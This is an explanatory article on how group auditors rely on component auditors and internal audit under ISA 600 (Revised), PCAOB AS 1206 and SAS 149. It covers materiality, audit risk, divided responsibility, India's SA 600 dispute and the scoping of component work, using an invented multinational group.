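# Relying on other auditors and on internal audit: the rules, the rechecking and the failures

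## What a group audit is and who relies on whom

A group audit is an audit of the combined accounts of a parent company and the businesses it controls. One firm signs the opinion on those accounts, but other people may do much of the checking. If a German company has a factory in Brazil, the factory keeps its records in Portuguese and under Brazilian law, and a local audit firm will usually understand them better than the parent's auditor in Germany. The parent's auditor therefore asks the local firm to do part of the audit, and must then decide how far to trust its work. Local firms have taken on larger roles as companies' global operations have grown, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

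The *group auditor* is the partner and team who sign the opinion. A *component* is any part of the group that they treat as one unit when they plan the work, and a *component auditor* does audit work on a component for them.

### The three rule-books

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national regulators adopt, sometimes with additions. The standard for group audits is *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), which applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023. It supplements the general standards and does not replace them, as the English accountancy institute ICAEW explained in *The changing nature of group audits* (2024).

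The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects those auditors. It calls the group auditor the "lead auditor" and a component auditor an "other auditor". Its standard on planning, *AS 2101*, defines both terms. The latest version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the auditing standards for US private companies. Its new standard on group audits, SAS 149, covers financial periods ending on or after 15 December 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming*. The Journal of Accountancy noted that the AICPA aligned SAS 149 with ISA 600 but kept an American option that lets the signing firm refer in its report to another firm's audit of part of the group. The AICPA calls that other firm a "referred-to auditor".

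### What an opinion promises

A company's management prepares the accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules in all material respects, so that readers can have more confidence in the accounts. National versions of the general ISA differ little from the international text, and the description below follows *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), from the Irish regulator, IAASA.

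An auditor who signs a clean opinion has obtained *reasonable assurance* that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. IAASA describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The opinion does not cover the company's future survival or the skill of its managers.

An audit cannot give certainty, partly because some figures in the accounts, such as the value of a doubtful loan, are estimates that no amount of testing will turn into facts. Auditors also have no power of search. They may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, they are not experts in spotting forgeries, and managers who collude can give them convincing false papers. They have to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, although IAASA does not let them skip a test that has no substitute merely because it is difficult or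 expensive. Auditors who cannot reach reasonable assurance must qualify the opinion or, if that is not enough, decline to give one or resign.

The allowance for forged documents matters a good deal in a group, where the person who signs may never see the original.

A *misstatement* is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It can be in an amount, the heading the amount appears under, or the note that should explain it. If a Brazilian subsidiary books a January sale in December, that is a misstatement whether a clerk misread the date or a manager wanted the year's results to look better.

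### How subsidiaries' figures become group figures

Head office combines the figures by *consolidation*. It adds the companies' accounts together line by line and then removes the effects of transactions between them. Suppose a German parent sells machines to its US subsidiary for 50 million euros, and the subsidiary sells them to customers for 60 million. The two companies' accounts show 110 million of revenue in total, but the group has sold only 60 million to outside customers, so head office removes the other 50 million. Loans between group companies cancel in the same way. Head office must also adjust the figures of any subsidiary that uses different accounting policies or closes its books on a different date.

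A component auditor who tests the US subsidiary's books sees one side of that machine sale. The IAASB makes the group auditor responsible for testing the consolidation, including whether it covers every company it should.

A component auditor may test a unit that is not a legal company. The group auditor may treat three similar subsidiaries with the same management and accounting system as one component, and may treat an office that processes transactions for the whole group as a component. The group-audit rules also apply to a bank that is a single company in law if its branches keep separate ledgers.

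The example from here on is an invented group with 4 billion euros in revenue, 200 million in profit before tax and 1 billion in cash.

| Part of the group | Share of revenue | Revenue (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| German parent | 40% | 1,600 |
| US subsidiary | 25% | 1,000 |
| Brazilian subsidiary | 15% | 600 |
| Sixteen small sales companies | 20% together | 800 together, 50 each on average |
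| Singapore treasury company | almost none | almost none |

The Singapore company manages the group's money and has almost no revenue, but it holds 600 million of the group's cash, three times the group's annual profit. Any loans from sister companies that funded this balance cancel on consolidation, but the full 600 million still appears on the group's balance sheet. The Singapore company's auditor and the group auditor belong to different networks. A network is a set of legally separate firms that share a brand, such as EY or KPMG.

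### Materiality and performance materiality

A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions that readers make based on the accounts. For the example group, the auditor has set materiality at 10 million euros, which is 5% of profit before tax. IAASA does not hold auditors responsible for detecting misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole. An error of 8 million in the Brazilian subsidiary's stock might be enormous for Brazil and still fall below the group threshold. In Singapore, however, overstating the bank balance by less than 2% would exceed that threshold.

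A small undisclosed payment to a director may matter more to readers than a large error in the stock count. Auditors cannot practicably design tests to find errors that matter only because of their nature, but the IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) requires them to consider nature as well as size when they judge the errors the company has left uncorrected.

Auditors plan their tests around a figure below the full 10 million, called *performance materiality*, to make it unlikely that smaller errors add up to a material one. In the example it is 7.5 million. If they aimed to catch only errors of 10 million, they might find a 3 million error in stock, which the company declines to correct, and miss an 8 million error in customer debts. Neither error is material alone, but both inflate profit, so together they overstate it by 11 million and the opinion is wrong.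 Tests that aim at 7.5 million should catch the 8 million error, and the other 2.5 million leaves room for small errors that stay in the accounts. Errors can also add up across subsidiaries when separate teams test each one, so the group auditor sets an even lower limit for each component.

### Audit risk

*Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. Both IAASA and the PCAOB, in the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, describe it as a function of two other risks, and the simplest such function multiplies them:

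audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement lies with the company, so auditors can assess it but not lower it. It combines *inherent risk*, which is how prone a figure is to error before considering the company's controls, with *control risk*, which is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss a material error. Auditors can lower it by testing more, choosing better tests or supervising more closely, and they have to lower it further for riskier figures.

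An appendix to the PCAOB's rules on sampling, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, contains the multiplication in full:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. AP and TD are the two parts of detection risk. AP is the risk that *analytical procedures* (comparisons of a figure with what the auditor would expect) and other relevant tests miss the error. TD is the risk that the *test of details*, a check of individual items such as invoices, misses it as well.

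For the money that customers owe the Brazilian subsidiary, an auditor might assume that inherent risk is at its maximum, 100%, and that the company's controls would catch a large error about half the time, making control risk 50%. For audit risk to be 5%, the figure in the PCAOB's illustration, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. If comparing the debts with recent sales would miss the error half the time, the check of individual invoices can miss it at most 20% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

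The PCAOB warns that the model is not a formula that includes every relevant factor, and IAASA treats risk assessment as professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Nobody observes that a control works half the time. When the risks are multiplied, 5% is the chance that an error gets past both the company's controls and the auditor, but the auditor misses one in ten of the errors still in the accounts when the audit starts.

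### A miss on top of a miss

In a group, the auditor who checks the Brazilian invoices may not be the one who signs. Paragraph 8 of ISA 600 deals with this. Detection risk in a group audit, as the IAASB describes it there, includes the risk that a component auditor does not detect a misstatement that could be material to the group, and that the group auditor does not detect it either. The IAASB offers no formula, but the multiplied model extends easily:

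detection risk = chance that the component auditor misses the error × chance that the group auditor then misses it too

Suppose the Brazilian audit team misses 20% of material errors after all its tests, and the group auditor's review catches half of those. Detection risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and with the same 50% risk of material misstatement as before, audit risk stays at 5%. If the group auditor merely files the Brazilian team's report, it catches none of the missed errors, so detection risk is 20% and audit risk doubles to 10%.

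The two chances in the sum above are not independent, and treating them as if they were gives the wrong answer. A group auditor who reads the component auditor's file sees the same documents the component auditor saw. If a forged Singapore bank statement is good enough to satisfy the local firm, a copy will probably satisfy the group auditor too, whose chance of missing the error is then close to 100%. Evidence that reaches the group auditor by another route, such as a letter straight from the bank, would lower that chance. So might contradictions between what the component auditor, the local managers and head office each report, which the IAASB expects group auditors to stay alert for.

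For some errors, the group auditor is the only check. If head office forgets to take out the 50 million of machine sales between Germany and the United States, the error will remain even if the component auditors in both countries do flawless work.

### Other auditors and internal auditors

Component auditors are external auditors. They may come from another office of the group auditor's firm, from a network firm or, as in Singapore, from outside the network. Under ISA 600 they count as members of the audit team and must follow the independence rules for the group audit. IAASA, following the international ethics code, explains that independent auditors must be free of influences that could compromise the opinion and must also appear so to others. If a component auditor does not comply with the independence rules, the group auditor has to get the evidence without that auditor's involvement.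 The PCAOB also requires the lead auditor to get from each other auditor a written description of any relationships with the client that might reasonably bear on that auditor's independence.

A component auditor often also audits the subsidiary's own accounts, because local law may require it. The group auditor may use that work if it is suitable for the group audit. The Singapore firm might therefore send the group auditor results from tests it planned for readers of the subsidiary's much smaller accounts.

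Internal auditors work for the company, as employees or contractors, and evaluate its controls and risk management. They cannot be independent of it as external auditors must be, although the company pays external auditors too. The PCAOB lets the lead auditor take internal audit's activities into account when choosing which locations to test. Under all three rule-books, external auditors can also use some of internal audit's work as evidence, after testing whether the internal auditors are objective and competent enough. If the example group's internal auditors visited Singapore in the spring and found the bank reconciliations in order, the group auditor could use that finding to plan its own work there, but could not treat it as independent evidence that the 600 million exists.

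## Who signs the opinion, and whether responsibility may be shared

Under ISA 600, the partner who leads a group audit has to judge whether the team will get enough evidence about the group to form an opinion. The partner makes this judgement before the firm takes on a client and again each time it continues with one. The IAASB suggests looking at how the group is organised, where it does its important business, whether one office processes transactions for several subsidiaries, and whether the team will have access to the managers and records it needs. With a new client, the partner can ask group management, the board and the previous auditor. With an existing client, the partner looks for what has changed, such as a large acquisition or new managers whose honesty and competence the auditor does not yet know.

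### Access to people and records

In the terms of the audit, group management must acknowledge that it has to provide all relevant information it is aware of, anything else the auditors ask for, and unrestricted access to people inside the group. The terms may also give the group auditor the right to work at any subsidiary or send another firm there, and may require the group to pass on what regulators have written to its subsidiaries about their financial reporting.

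Head office does not control the other audit firms, so it cannot promise their cooperation. The partner therefore also has to evaluate whether the group auditor will be able to be involved enough in each component auditor's work, and the group auditor has to ask each firm to confirm that it will cooperate. In the example group this matters most for Singapore, where the local firm belongs to a different network. The partner might ask whether anything limits what the Singapore firm may say or show to outsiders. If the firm cannot cooperate, the group auditor can change what it asks for or do the Singapore work without that firm. The PCAOB likewise expects a lead auditor to determine that it can communicate with each of the other auditors and get access to their working papers.

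When an auditor is denied access, the consequences depend partly on who is blocking it. Suppose head office refuses to let the auditor visit Singapore or speak to the treasurer there, who looks after 600 million euros, or 60 times materiality. If the partner concludes that the team cannot get enough evidence and would have to *disclaim* an opinion (report that it is unable to give one), the IAASB requires the partner to turn down a new client or resign from an existing one. In some countries the auditor serves a fixed term and the law forbids resignation, so the auditor does as much of the audit as possible and then issues the disclaimer.

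The IAASB suggests that, after a refusal of this kind, the auditor reconsider how far to believe group management's other answers and consider whether the refusal casts doubt on management's integrity.

If the obstacle is a law, a war or an epidemic, the partner has to consider the possible effects on the audit but does not have to withdraw from it. For example, a country might forbid a local audit firm to send its working papers abroad. The group auditor still needs the evidence and has to find another way to get it. It may encourage group management to talk to the regulators, which can help when the same law affects several audits. If the group auditor cannot get the evidence, it either qualifies its opinion, approving the accounts except for a stated matter, or disclaims an opinion.

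Minority stakes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the German parent owns 30% of a joint venture and accounts for it by the *equity method*, which brings the parent's share of the venture's profit and net assets into the group accounts without adding in the venture's accounts line by line. The parent does not control the venture, so it cannot order the managers there to give the auditor access to their records. The auditor can ask whether the joint-venture agreement gives the parent a right to information, whether the parent has someone on the venture's board, and what the venture's published accounts show. The parent must have some figures, since it needed them for its own consolidation. Companies use the equity method for investments they can influence significantly, so if the parent cannot get basic information from the venture, the auditor may ask whether the method is appropriate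 at all.

The partner also has to consider any restrictions that appear after the firm has accepted the work. The IAASB notes that a firm's financial priorities may limit how many subsidiaries the team tests or how many component auditors it can pay for, but the group auditor still needs enough evidence for the opinion, even if the fee is low.

### How much of the work the signing firm must do

A firm with good access might still do very little of the audit itself. *Proposed Revision in SA 600 for Public Comments* (2024), from India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), mentions "letter box audits", where a company has its legal home in one country and all its operations in another. Concern about these audits was one reason the IAASB began revising ISA 600 in 2015. The revised standard still sets no minimum share of the work that the firm must do itself, but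 the partner must be involved enough throughout the audit, including in the component auditors' work, to determine whether the significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate.

The PCAOB has a more detailed test in AS 2101. The partner has to decide whether the firm's own participation is sufficient for it to act as lead auditor. The partner weighs together the importance of the parts the firm audits itself (judged by their nature as well as their size), how the risk in those parts compares with the risk in the parts other firms audit, and how closely the firm supervises the other auditors. The engagement quality reviewer, an auditor from outside the team, has to review the partner's decision, according to the PCAOB's explanation of the rule in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Planning and Supervision of Audits* (2022).

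Supervising other auditors counts toward a firm's participation in the audit, so a firm that audits only the German parent, with 40% of the group's revenue, could still sign for the whole group if it supervised the other auditors closely enough. The signing firm does not supervise a referred-to auditor, which takes responsibility for its own part, so the PCAOB limits the share that referred-to auditors can audit. If together they audit more than 50% of the company's assets or revenues, the signing firm's participation is "ordinarily" not sufficient.

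Exceeding 50% on either measure is enough. Suppose the example group lists its shares in New York, so the PCAOB's rules apply, and the lead auditor wants to leave three subsidiaries to referred-to auditors. The asset percentages below are invented, like the rest of the example, and are based on each company's assets after consolidation.

| Subsidiary | Share of group revenue | Share of group assets |
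|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 22% |
| Brazil | 15% | 12% |
| Singapore | almost none | 20% |
| Together | about 40% | 54% |

The plan is acceptable by revenue but not by assets, so the lead auditor would ordinarily have to supervise the auditors of at least one of the three.

The limit measures size, which is only a rough guide to risk. If the lead auditor referred only to the Singapore firm, referred-to auditors would account for 20% of assets and almost no revenue. That is well inside the limit, but the most worrying balance in the group would be outside the lead auditor's supervision. The partner would have to catch this under the comparison of risks, which relies on judgement and has no numerical threshold.

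Many listed American companies also need an audit opinion on their internal controls. The PCAOB allows only the lead auditor of the accounts to be the lead auditor of the controls, so a company cannot hire a different firm to sign the controls opinion.

### Naming the other firm in the report

The two sets of rules differ most on what the signed report may contain. Paragraph 53 of the IAASB's ISA 600 forbids the group auditor to refer to a component auditor in the report unless law or regulation requires it. If a reference is required, the report must indicate that it does not diminish the partner's or the firm's responsibility for the opinion.

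The international rule used to be looser. According to NFRA, the 2002 version of ISA 600 allowed a principal auditor to base the group audit opinion solely on another auditor's report about a subsidiary, where national rules permitted it. The IAASB replaced that version in 2009, reportedly after several large frauds at multinational groups that had more than one audit firm.

American auditors have been able to divide responsibility for decades, and the PCAOB kept that option when it adopted the profession's existing standards in 2003. The 2022 rules preserved the option but ended an arrangement in which a lead auditor could take responsibility for another firm's work under a separate, older standard. That standard called for inquiries into the other firm's reputation and independence and for coordination with it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206* and its companion rules, the lead auditor must now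 either supervise the other firm as part of its own team or openly divide responsibility with it.

A lead auditor that wants to divide responsibility has to tell the other firm so in writing. It also needs several things to be in place:

- The other firm states in writing that it is independent under PCAOB and SEC rules and holds the licences that local law requires.
- The other firm confirms that both its audit work and its report followed the PCAOB's standards.
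- The lead auditor concludes, from inquiries and from what it learns during the audit, that the other firm is familiar with the relevant accounting rules, PCAOB standards and SEC reporting requirements.
- The other firm is registered with the PCAOB, if it plays a "substantial role" in the lead auditor's report or if the subsidiary is itself an issuer of securities, a broker or a dealer under the US rules.
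- If the subsidiary's accounts follow different accounting rules from the group's, one of the two firms has audited the adjustments that convert them, and the lead auditor's report identifies which.

The lead auditor remains responsible for the consolidation. It must coordinate with the referred-to auditor to make sure someone tests how the subsidiary's figures enter the group accounts, including the removal of sales between group companies.

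The second condition could be a hurdle for the example group. Its US subsidiary is a private company, so an auditor of its own accounts would normally follow AICPA standards. If that firm has not also audited to PCAOB standards, the lead auditor cannot divide responsibility with it. Under AS 1206, the lead auditor must then do whatever work at the subsidiary it needs for its own opinion, qualify or disclaim the opinion, or withdraw. If it qualifies the opinion, it must give its reasons and disclose how much of the accounts the qualification affects.

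### Two reports on the same subsidiary

The difference is easiest to see in the wording. Suppose an invented American firm, Dalton Reeve LLP, audits the US subsidiary. The subsidiary keeps its accounts under US accounting principles, while the German group reports under International Financial Reporting Standards. Under the ISAs, the central part of the group auditor's report might read like this, much shortened:

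> In our opinion, the consolidated accounts give a true and fair view of the group's financial position at 31 December 2026 and of its results and cash flows for the year, in accordance with International Financial Reporting Standards. We directed, supervised and reviewed the audit work across the group, and we alone are responsible for this opinion.

Dalton Reeve may have spent months on the subsidiary, but its name does not appear. If the lead auditor divides responsibility under AS 1206, the equivalent passage might be:

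> In our opinion, based on our audit and on the report of Dalton Reeve LLP, the consolidated accounts present fairly, in all material respects, the group's position, results and cash flows. We did not audit the US subsidiary, which makes up 22% of the group's assets and 25% of its revenue. Dalton Reeve LLP audited the subsidiary's accounts, which follow US accounting principles, and our opinion on the amounts in those accounts is based solely on its report. We audited the adjustments that convert those amounts to International Financial Reporting Standards.

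The lead auditor must name the other firm, refer to its report and state the size of its share. The PCAOB lets the lead auditor express the share in dollars or percentages, using assets, revenues or another suitable measure. If Dalton Reeve had qualified its own opinion, the lead auditor would have to mention the qualification and how it was dealt with, unless the matter was clearly trivial to the group.

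Reports that divide responsibility are unusual. When the PCAOB adopted AS 1206, it described the situations the standard covers as "infrequent", according to the SEC notice, and called divided responsibility under the older standard "relatively uncommon". According to NFRA's summary of the PCAOB's explanation, typical cases are an equity-method investment, or a company that the group bought late in the year and that already had a different auditor. In those cases the lead auditor has had little chance to supervise the other auditor.

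Auditors of private American groups have the same option under SAS 149, which first applies to groups with a December year-end in the audit of their 2026 accounts. The option may also affect groups outside the United States. If the example group's US subsidiary had subsidiaries of its own, Dalton Reeve could sign an opinion on that smaller group and rely on another firm for part of it. The German auditor, working under the ISAs, would still need evidence about that part for the opinion on the whole group.

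### Arguments for and against dividing responsibility

Readers of the American report learn that Dalton Reeve, rather than the signing firm, checked a quarter of the revenue. They can look up Dalton Reeve's record and decide how far to trust the US figures. If those figures turn out to be wrong, they know whose audit to examine first. Readers of the ISA report cannot tell whether the signing firm itself tested 90% of the revenue or 40%. The board learns more, because the IAASB requires the group auditor to give it an overview of the work at the components and of the auditor's planned involvement there, and to report any concerns about the quality of a component auditor's work. Shareholders do not receive that communication.

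Dividing responsibility also gives the auditor an honest option when it cannot supervise another firm's work in time. Suppose the German group buys an American company in November, when another firm has nearly finished auditing it. To use that work, an ISA group auditor has to examine it closely enough to judge whether it suits the group audit, and may have only a few weeks to do so. If it cannot, it has to qualify its opinion. Readers may be better off with a clean opinion that openly relies on another firm's audit than with a qualified one.

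When responsibility is divided, the signing auditor does not review how the referred-to firm did its work, so it loses the chance to catch errors that firm missed. But the referred-to firm may look harder for errors than a component auditor would, because it audits the subsidiary's own accounts and plans its tests for a smaller company, while a component auditor works to a limit set by the group auditor. It is therefore uncertain whether dividing responsibility makes ordinary errors more likely to go undetected.

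The argument against dividing responsibility is stronger where a fraud runs through more than one company. Suppose the German parent lends 30 million euros to a company that appears to be independent, and that company uses the money to buy machines from the US subsidiary at an inflated price. The parent's auditor sees a loan, the subsidiary's auditor sees a sale to an outside customer, and each transaction looks reasonable alone. An auditor who could look at both sets of records would have a better chance of noticing that the group was paying for its own sales. The lead auditor's duty to test the consolidation might not help, because on paper no transaction took place between group companies. The PCAOB's rules on related parties add to what the lead auditor must do with a referred-to auditor, which may reduce this risk.

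Sole responsibility also disadvantages other audit firms. A partner who must answer for the whole audit will prefer component auditors whose methods and training are familiar, and these are easiest to find in the partner's own network. Small firms that now audit subsidiaries could lose that work. This risk was the main objection when India tried to end divided responsibility.

### India's dispute over SA 600

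The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), the country's professional body for accountants, wrote SA 600, India's 2002 standard on using another auditor's work. Under SA 600, the principal auditor (India's term for the group auditor) is not responsible for work entrusted to other auditors unless something should have aroused suspicion about its reliability. The principal auditor must consider the other auditor's competence only if that auditor is not an ICAI member. SA 600 does not allow the principal auditor to review the other auditor's working papers, and the ICAI's code of ethics denies any right to see them.

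In September 2024 NFRA proposed replacing SA 600 with a version of the revised ISA 600 for listed and other large companies, except state-owned enterprises, banks and insurers. It cited three finance companies in the Reliance Capital group, which faced allegations of fraud totalling 290 billion rupees; Dewan Housing Finance, a mortgage lender that faced allegations of 340 billion; and IL&FS, an infrastructure group that collapsed with debts of 900 billion. NFRA found that principal auditors had relied mechanically on the other auditors' work despite obvious signs that money was leaving through subsidiaries. One principal auditor told NFRA that it was not obliged to evaluate fraud risk in the other group companies and had no access to the books of subsidiaries that other firms audited.

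Some of the auditors' explanations resemble the machine-sale example. There were suspicions of *evergreening*, in which a lender provides new money so that a borrower can appear to repay an old loan. The auditors answered that they had noted various transactions between group companies, but that no evergreening had occurred in the company they audited. That could be true of each company separately even if the group as a whole was evergreening loans.

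NFRA also reviewed 100 large and medium-sized listed companies, excluding banks and insurers. Of these, 23 had more than 50 subsidiaries, joint ventures and associates. Component auditors had audited more than half of total assets in 18 of the companies, and more than half of revenue in 17. If those component auditors were referred-to auditors under the American rules, the signing firms ordinarily could not have acted as lead auditors.

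These cases are good evidence against the Indian rule of 2002, but weaker evidence against dividing responsibility under the PCAOB's rules. Under AS 1206, a lead auditor must be satisfied that the other firm knows the relevant rules, and ordinarily cannot divide responsibility for more than half of the group. An Indian principal auditor could presume that a fellow member was competent, and faced no such limit. NFRA was also arguing for change, and its summary does not establish that auditors responsible for the whole group would have caught the frauds. Auditors who ignored obvious signs in their own files might well have ignored them in another firm's.

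The ICAI's governing council called for a halt to the revision on 17 September 2024, according to The Accountant (2024). The institute argued that sole responsibility would favour large firms at the expense of small and medium-sized ones, because principal auditors would insist that firms in their own networks audit important subsidiaries. NFRA replied that nobody had observed this, that shareholders appoint auditors on the advice of audit committees, and that the law limits how many companies one accountant may audit. By NFRA's count, the new rule would apply to about 7,850 companies, which have about 24,500 subsidiaries and joint ventures. Together these make up less than 2% of India's 1.75 million active companies, so NFRA expected no significant effect on the number of audits that small firms do.

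The count does not fully answer the objection. It gives every company the same weight, although a subsidiary of a listed group probably pays its auditor far more than a typical small private company does. According to NFRA's own figures, 2,500 to 3,000 firms audit the companies under its rules, and most are sole practitioners or very small firms with one or two such clients. Nobody had seen principal auditors push small firms out under the old rule, but that rule gave them little reason to, so this is weak evidence about what they would do under the new one. Experience in countries that have long applied ISA 600 would be better evidence, but neither side seems to have used it much.

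According to a ministry statement on TaxGuru, eight of the 11 NFRA board members present in November 2024 voted for the change, including the representatives of the central bank, the securities regulator and the national audit office, and the three ICAI representatives opposed it. The board also recommended making *joint auditors*, two or more firms that sign the same opinion together, jointly and severally liable, according to The Week's *NFRA board recommends changes to auditing standards SA 600 SA 299* (2024). Unlike divided responsibility, this could make each joint auditor answer for the whole.

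The decision belongs to India's corporate affairs ministry, and NFRA wanted the new standards to apply from 1 April 2026. In December 2025 the ICAI's council approved a competing revision of SA 600, according to Rediff's *ICAI Approves SA 600 Revisions for Group Audits*. CAalley quoted Keshav Sehgal, a partner at an Indian accounting firm, as saying that the ICAI's version also reinforced the group auditor's overall responsibility and improved the oversight of component auditors, so the two sides may have moved closer than their public statements suggest. On 1 April 2026 the ministry was still meeting both bodies about the two versions. CAalley's *India may soon notify new audit standards after prolonged regulatory tussle* (2026), which reprints an Economic Times report, described a decision as likely soon, but the dispute appears to have been unresolved in early December 2026. Until the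 ministry decides, the 2002 standard stays in force, and a principal auditor in India can still sign for a group while disclaiming responsibility for most of its assets.

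## Choosing where in the group to do audit work

The group auditor cannot test everything in all twenty companies of the example group, so it has to choose which companies to work on and what to test there. Auditors call this *scoping*. Until the audits of 2024 accounts, the international rule required group auditors to sort the companies by importance and do a set kind of work for each class. Group auditors now start from what might be wrong in the group accounts and ask where in the group the error would be.

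### Significant components

Under the earlier ISA 600, the group auditor first decided which components were *significant*, and this determined the work done on each one. The New Zealand edition, the External Reporting Board's (XRB) *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 600* (2011), defines a component as significant if it is large enough to matter to the group on its own, or if something about its business makes a significant risk of material misstatement likely.

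| Component | Work the auditor had to do |
|---|---|
| Significant because of its size | A full audit of its figures |
| Significant because of a particular risk | A full audit, an audit of the balances at risk, or specified procedures aimed at the risk |
| Not significant | Analytical procedures at group level, with more work only if the evidence as a whole fell short |

Analytical procedures at group level can be quite light. The auditor might see that the sixteen small sales companies together sold 800 million euros of goods this year and 770 million last year, note that prices rose by 4%, and conclude that the total looks right without opening an invoice. If that was not enough, the auditor had to pick some of the smaller companies for closer work and vary the choice over time. The IAASB had at first made this variation optional. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2007), the staff's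 account of how the board reached its decisions, some commenters feared that certain companies would go untouched for years, and the board made the variation compulsory.

For the size test, the guidance suggested applying a percentage to a benchmark such as group assets, liabilities, cash flows, profit or turnover. It gave 15% as an example and said a higher or lower figure might suit some groups. The 2007 document does not explain why the IAASB chose 15%. The figure was never a rule, but auditors probably used thresholds like it because they were easy to apply and to defend afterwards.

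The IAASB also moved the size test ahead of the risk test because of comments on its 2006 draft, which had put risk first. Commenters worried that an auditor who answered "yes" to the risk question would take this as permission to choose a lighter kind of work and never reach the size question, which required a full audit. The board had already wanted precise instructions, because its consultations had confirmed that firms audited groups in very different ways. These were sensible reasons, but they led auditors to start by ranking subsidiaries by size.

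### Sorting the example group

The sorting depends heavily on the benchmark. The table repeats the shares given earlier and adds invented asset shares for the German parent and the small sales companies.

| Part of the group | Share of revenue | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| German parent | 40% | 38% |
| US subsidiary | 25% | 22% |
| Brazilian subsidiary | 15% | 12% |
| Sixteen small sales companies | 20% together, 1.25% each on average | 8% together, 0.5% each on average |
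| Singapore treasury company | almost none | 20% |

If the auditor uses revenue, Germany and the United States are significant. Brazil has exactly 15% of revenue, and the example in the guidance was of components *exceeding* 15%, so a literal reader would leave out a company with 600 million euros of sales. Most auditors would presumably include it. Full audits would then cover 80% of revenue, and the other seventeen companies might get nothing beyond analytical procedures. These would be a poor test of the Singapore treasury company, because managers who invent a bank balance can keep it steady from year to year and record a plausible amount of interest on it, so the figure will match what the auditor expects.

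If the auditor uses assets, Singapore is significant and gets a full audit, while Brazil drops out. Both benchmarks were on the IAASB's list.

Under the earlier standard, a careful auditor would have caught the Singapore treasury company with the risk test. The XRB text gives the similar example of a small unit that trades foreign currency and so exposes the whole group to a significant risk. But an auditor who only ranked the companies by revenue could have missed it and still had a file in which every company had a label and the matching work.

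The IAASB criticised this way of planning in the explanation to its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2020). It wrote that planning around components, and around the significant ones, might not always involve the group auditor properly in assessing and responding to risks to the group accounts. It also wanted auditors to stop "defaulting" to a full audit of a component's figures. A full audit of the Singapore company would include its payroll and office rent, which could hardly matter to a group with 200 million euros of profit.

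### Starting from the group accounts

The revised standard does not use the category of "significant components". The IAASB describes the new method as thinking about what work to do, how to do it, who should do it and where.

The group auditor first has to understand the group's structure and locations, how similar its businesses are, how far they share computer systems and controls, which accounting policies they use, and how head office consolidates their figures. It also has to learn how each business's performance is measured, because targets can give managers a reason to misstate results. If the Brazilian managers' bonuses depend on December sales, for example, a January sale booked in December looks less like a clerical error.

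Component auditors may know things that head office does not. The group auditor must ask those it involves to report matters relevant to the risks in the group accounts, including *related parties* (people or companies with close ties to the group) that head office has not identified. It must also tell them about the related parties it already knows of. In the earlier example of a parent lending money to an apparently independent customer of its subsidiary, this exchange of information might reveal the connection.

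The group auditor then takes the large figures in the group accounts and asks what could be wrong with each. Accountants call the separate claims implied by a figure *assertions*. Reporting 1 billion euros of cash implies that the money exists and belongs to the group, and readers also assume that the group has not pledged it to a lender. Some risks arise only in certain places. The IAASB's example is a legal claim that affects only companies operating in one country.

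For the example group, the list might begin like this:

| What could be wrong in the group accounts | Where it would arise | Work the group auditor might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the cash does not exist, or the group cannot use it | Mostly Singapore | Audit of Singapore's cash balance, with letters direct from the banks |
| The group records sales in the wrong year | Mainly Brazil, which also has risky stock and customer debts | Full audit of Brazil's figures |
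| Stock is worth less than its recorded value | United States | Audit of US stock and the related purchases |
| The same invoicing error occurs in many companies | The sixteen small sales companies | One central test of all their sales |
| Sales between group companies remain in the total | Head office | Tests of the consolidation by the group auditor |

Singapore is now at the top of the list because of its cash, although its revenue has not changed.

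The revised standard describes three scopes of work at a component. The group auditor may have someone test all of the component's figures, which suits a company where most of them matter to the group, or one whose troubles raise doubts about whether the group can stay in business. It may instead choose an audit of one or more balances. The IAASB's example is a company that does little business but owns much of the group's land and buildings. Singapore is a similar case, with cash instead of land. Finally, the group auditor may ask for specific procedures where it needs evidence on only one or two claims, such as whether an asset exists.

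In Singapore, getting a letter from the bank would be a specific procedure. Auditing the whole cash balance seems better, because the auditor also needs to know whether the money is pledged and who can move it. Either would take less work than the full audit the asset benchmark would have required, but much more than the analytical procedures that might have followed from the revenue benchmark.

Size still matters under the new method. Some commenters objected to losing the idea of a significant component, and the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022) records that the board responded by listing factors that should influence the choice. These include the size and nature of a company's assets, liabilities and transactions relative to the group's, recent acquisitions, large changes in a business, unusual transactions, unexplained movements in the figures, and errors or weak controls that auditors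 found in earlier years. Germany will get a lot of attention under either method because it accounts for a large share of most balances.

The plan can also change during the audit. If the Brazilian team finds sales recorded in December that belong in January, and the Brazilian subsidiary follows a group-wide policy on when to record a sale, the group auditor has to consider whether other subsidiaries have made the same mistake, and may add companies to the plan.

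### Testing many companies at once

The sixteen sales companies are hard to deal with under any method, because an error in one of them is unlikely to be material to the group. But if each overstated its sales by 1.25%, or 625,000 euros on average, the total would reach the group's materiality of 10 million euros.

Suppose an office in Poland issues invoices and records payments for all sixteen companies. Auditors call this a *shared service centre*, and the group auditor can test all the companies' sales there. If the transactions are alike, the risks are the same and the controls work consistently, the auditor may treat the sales as a single population, as though one company had made them. The auditor can then usually work to the full 7.5 million euros of performance materiality, with no lower limit for each company.

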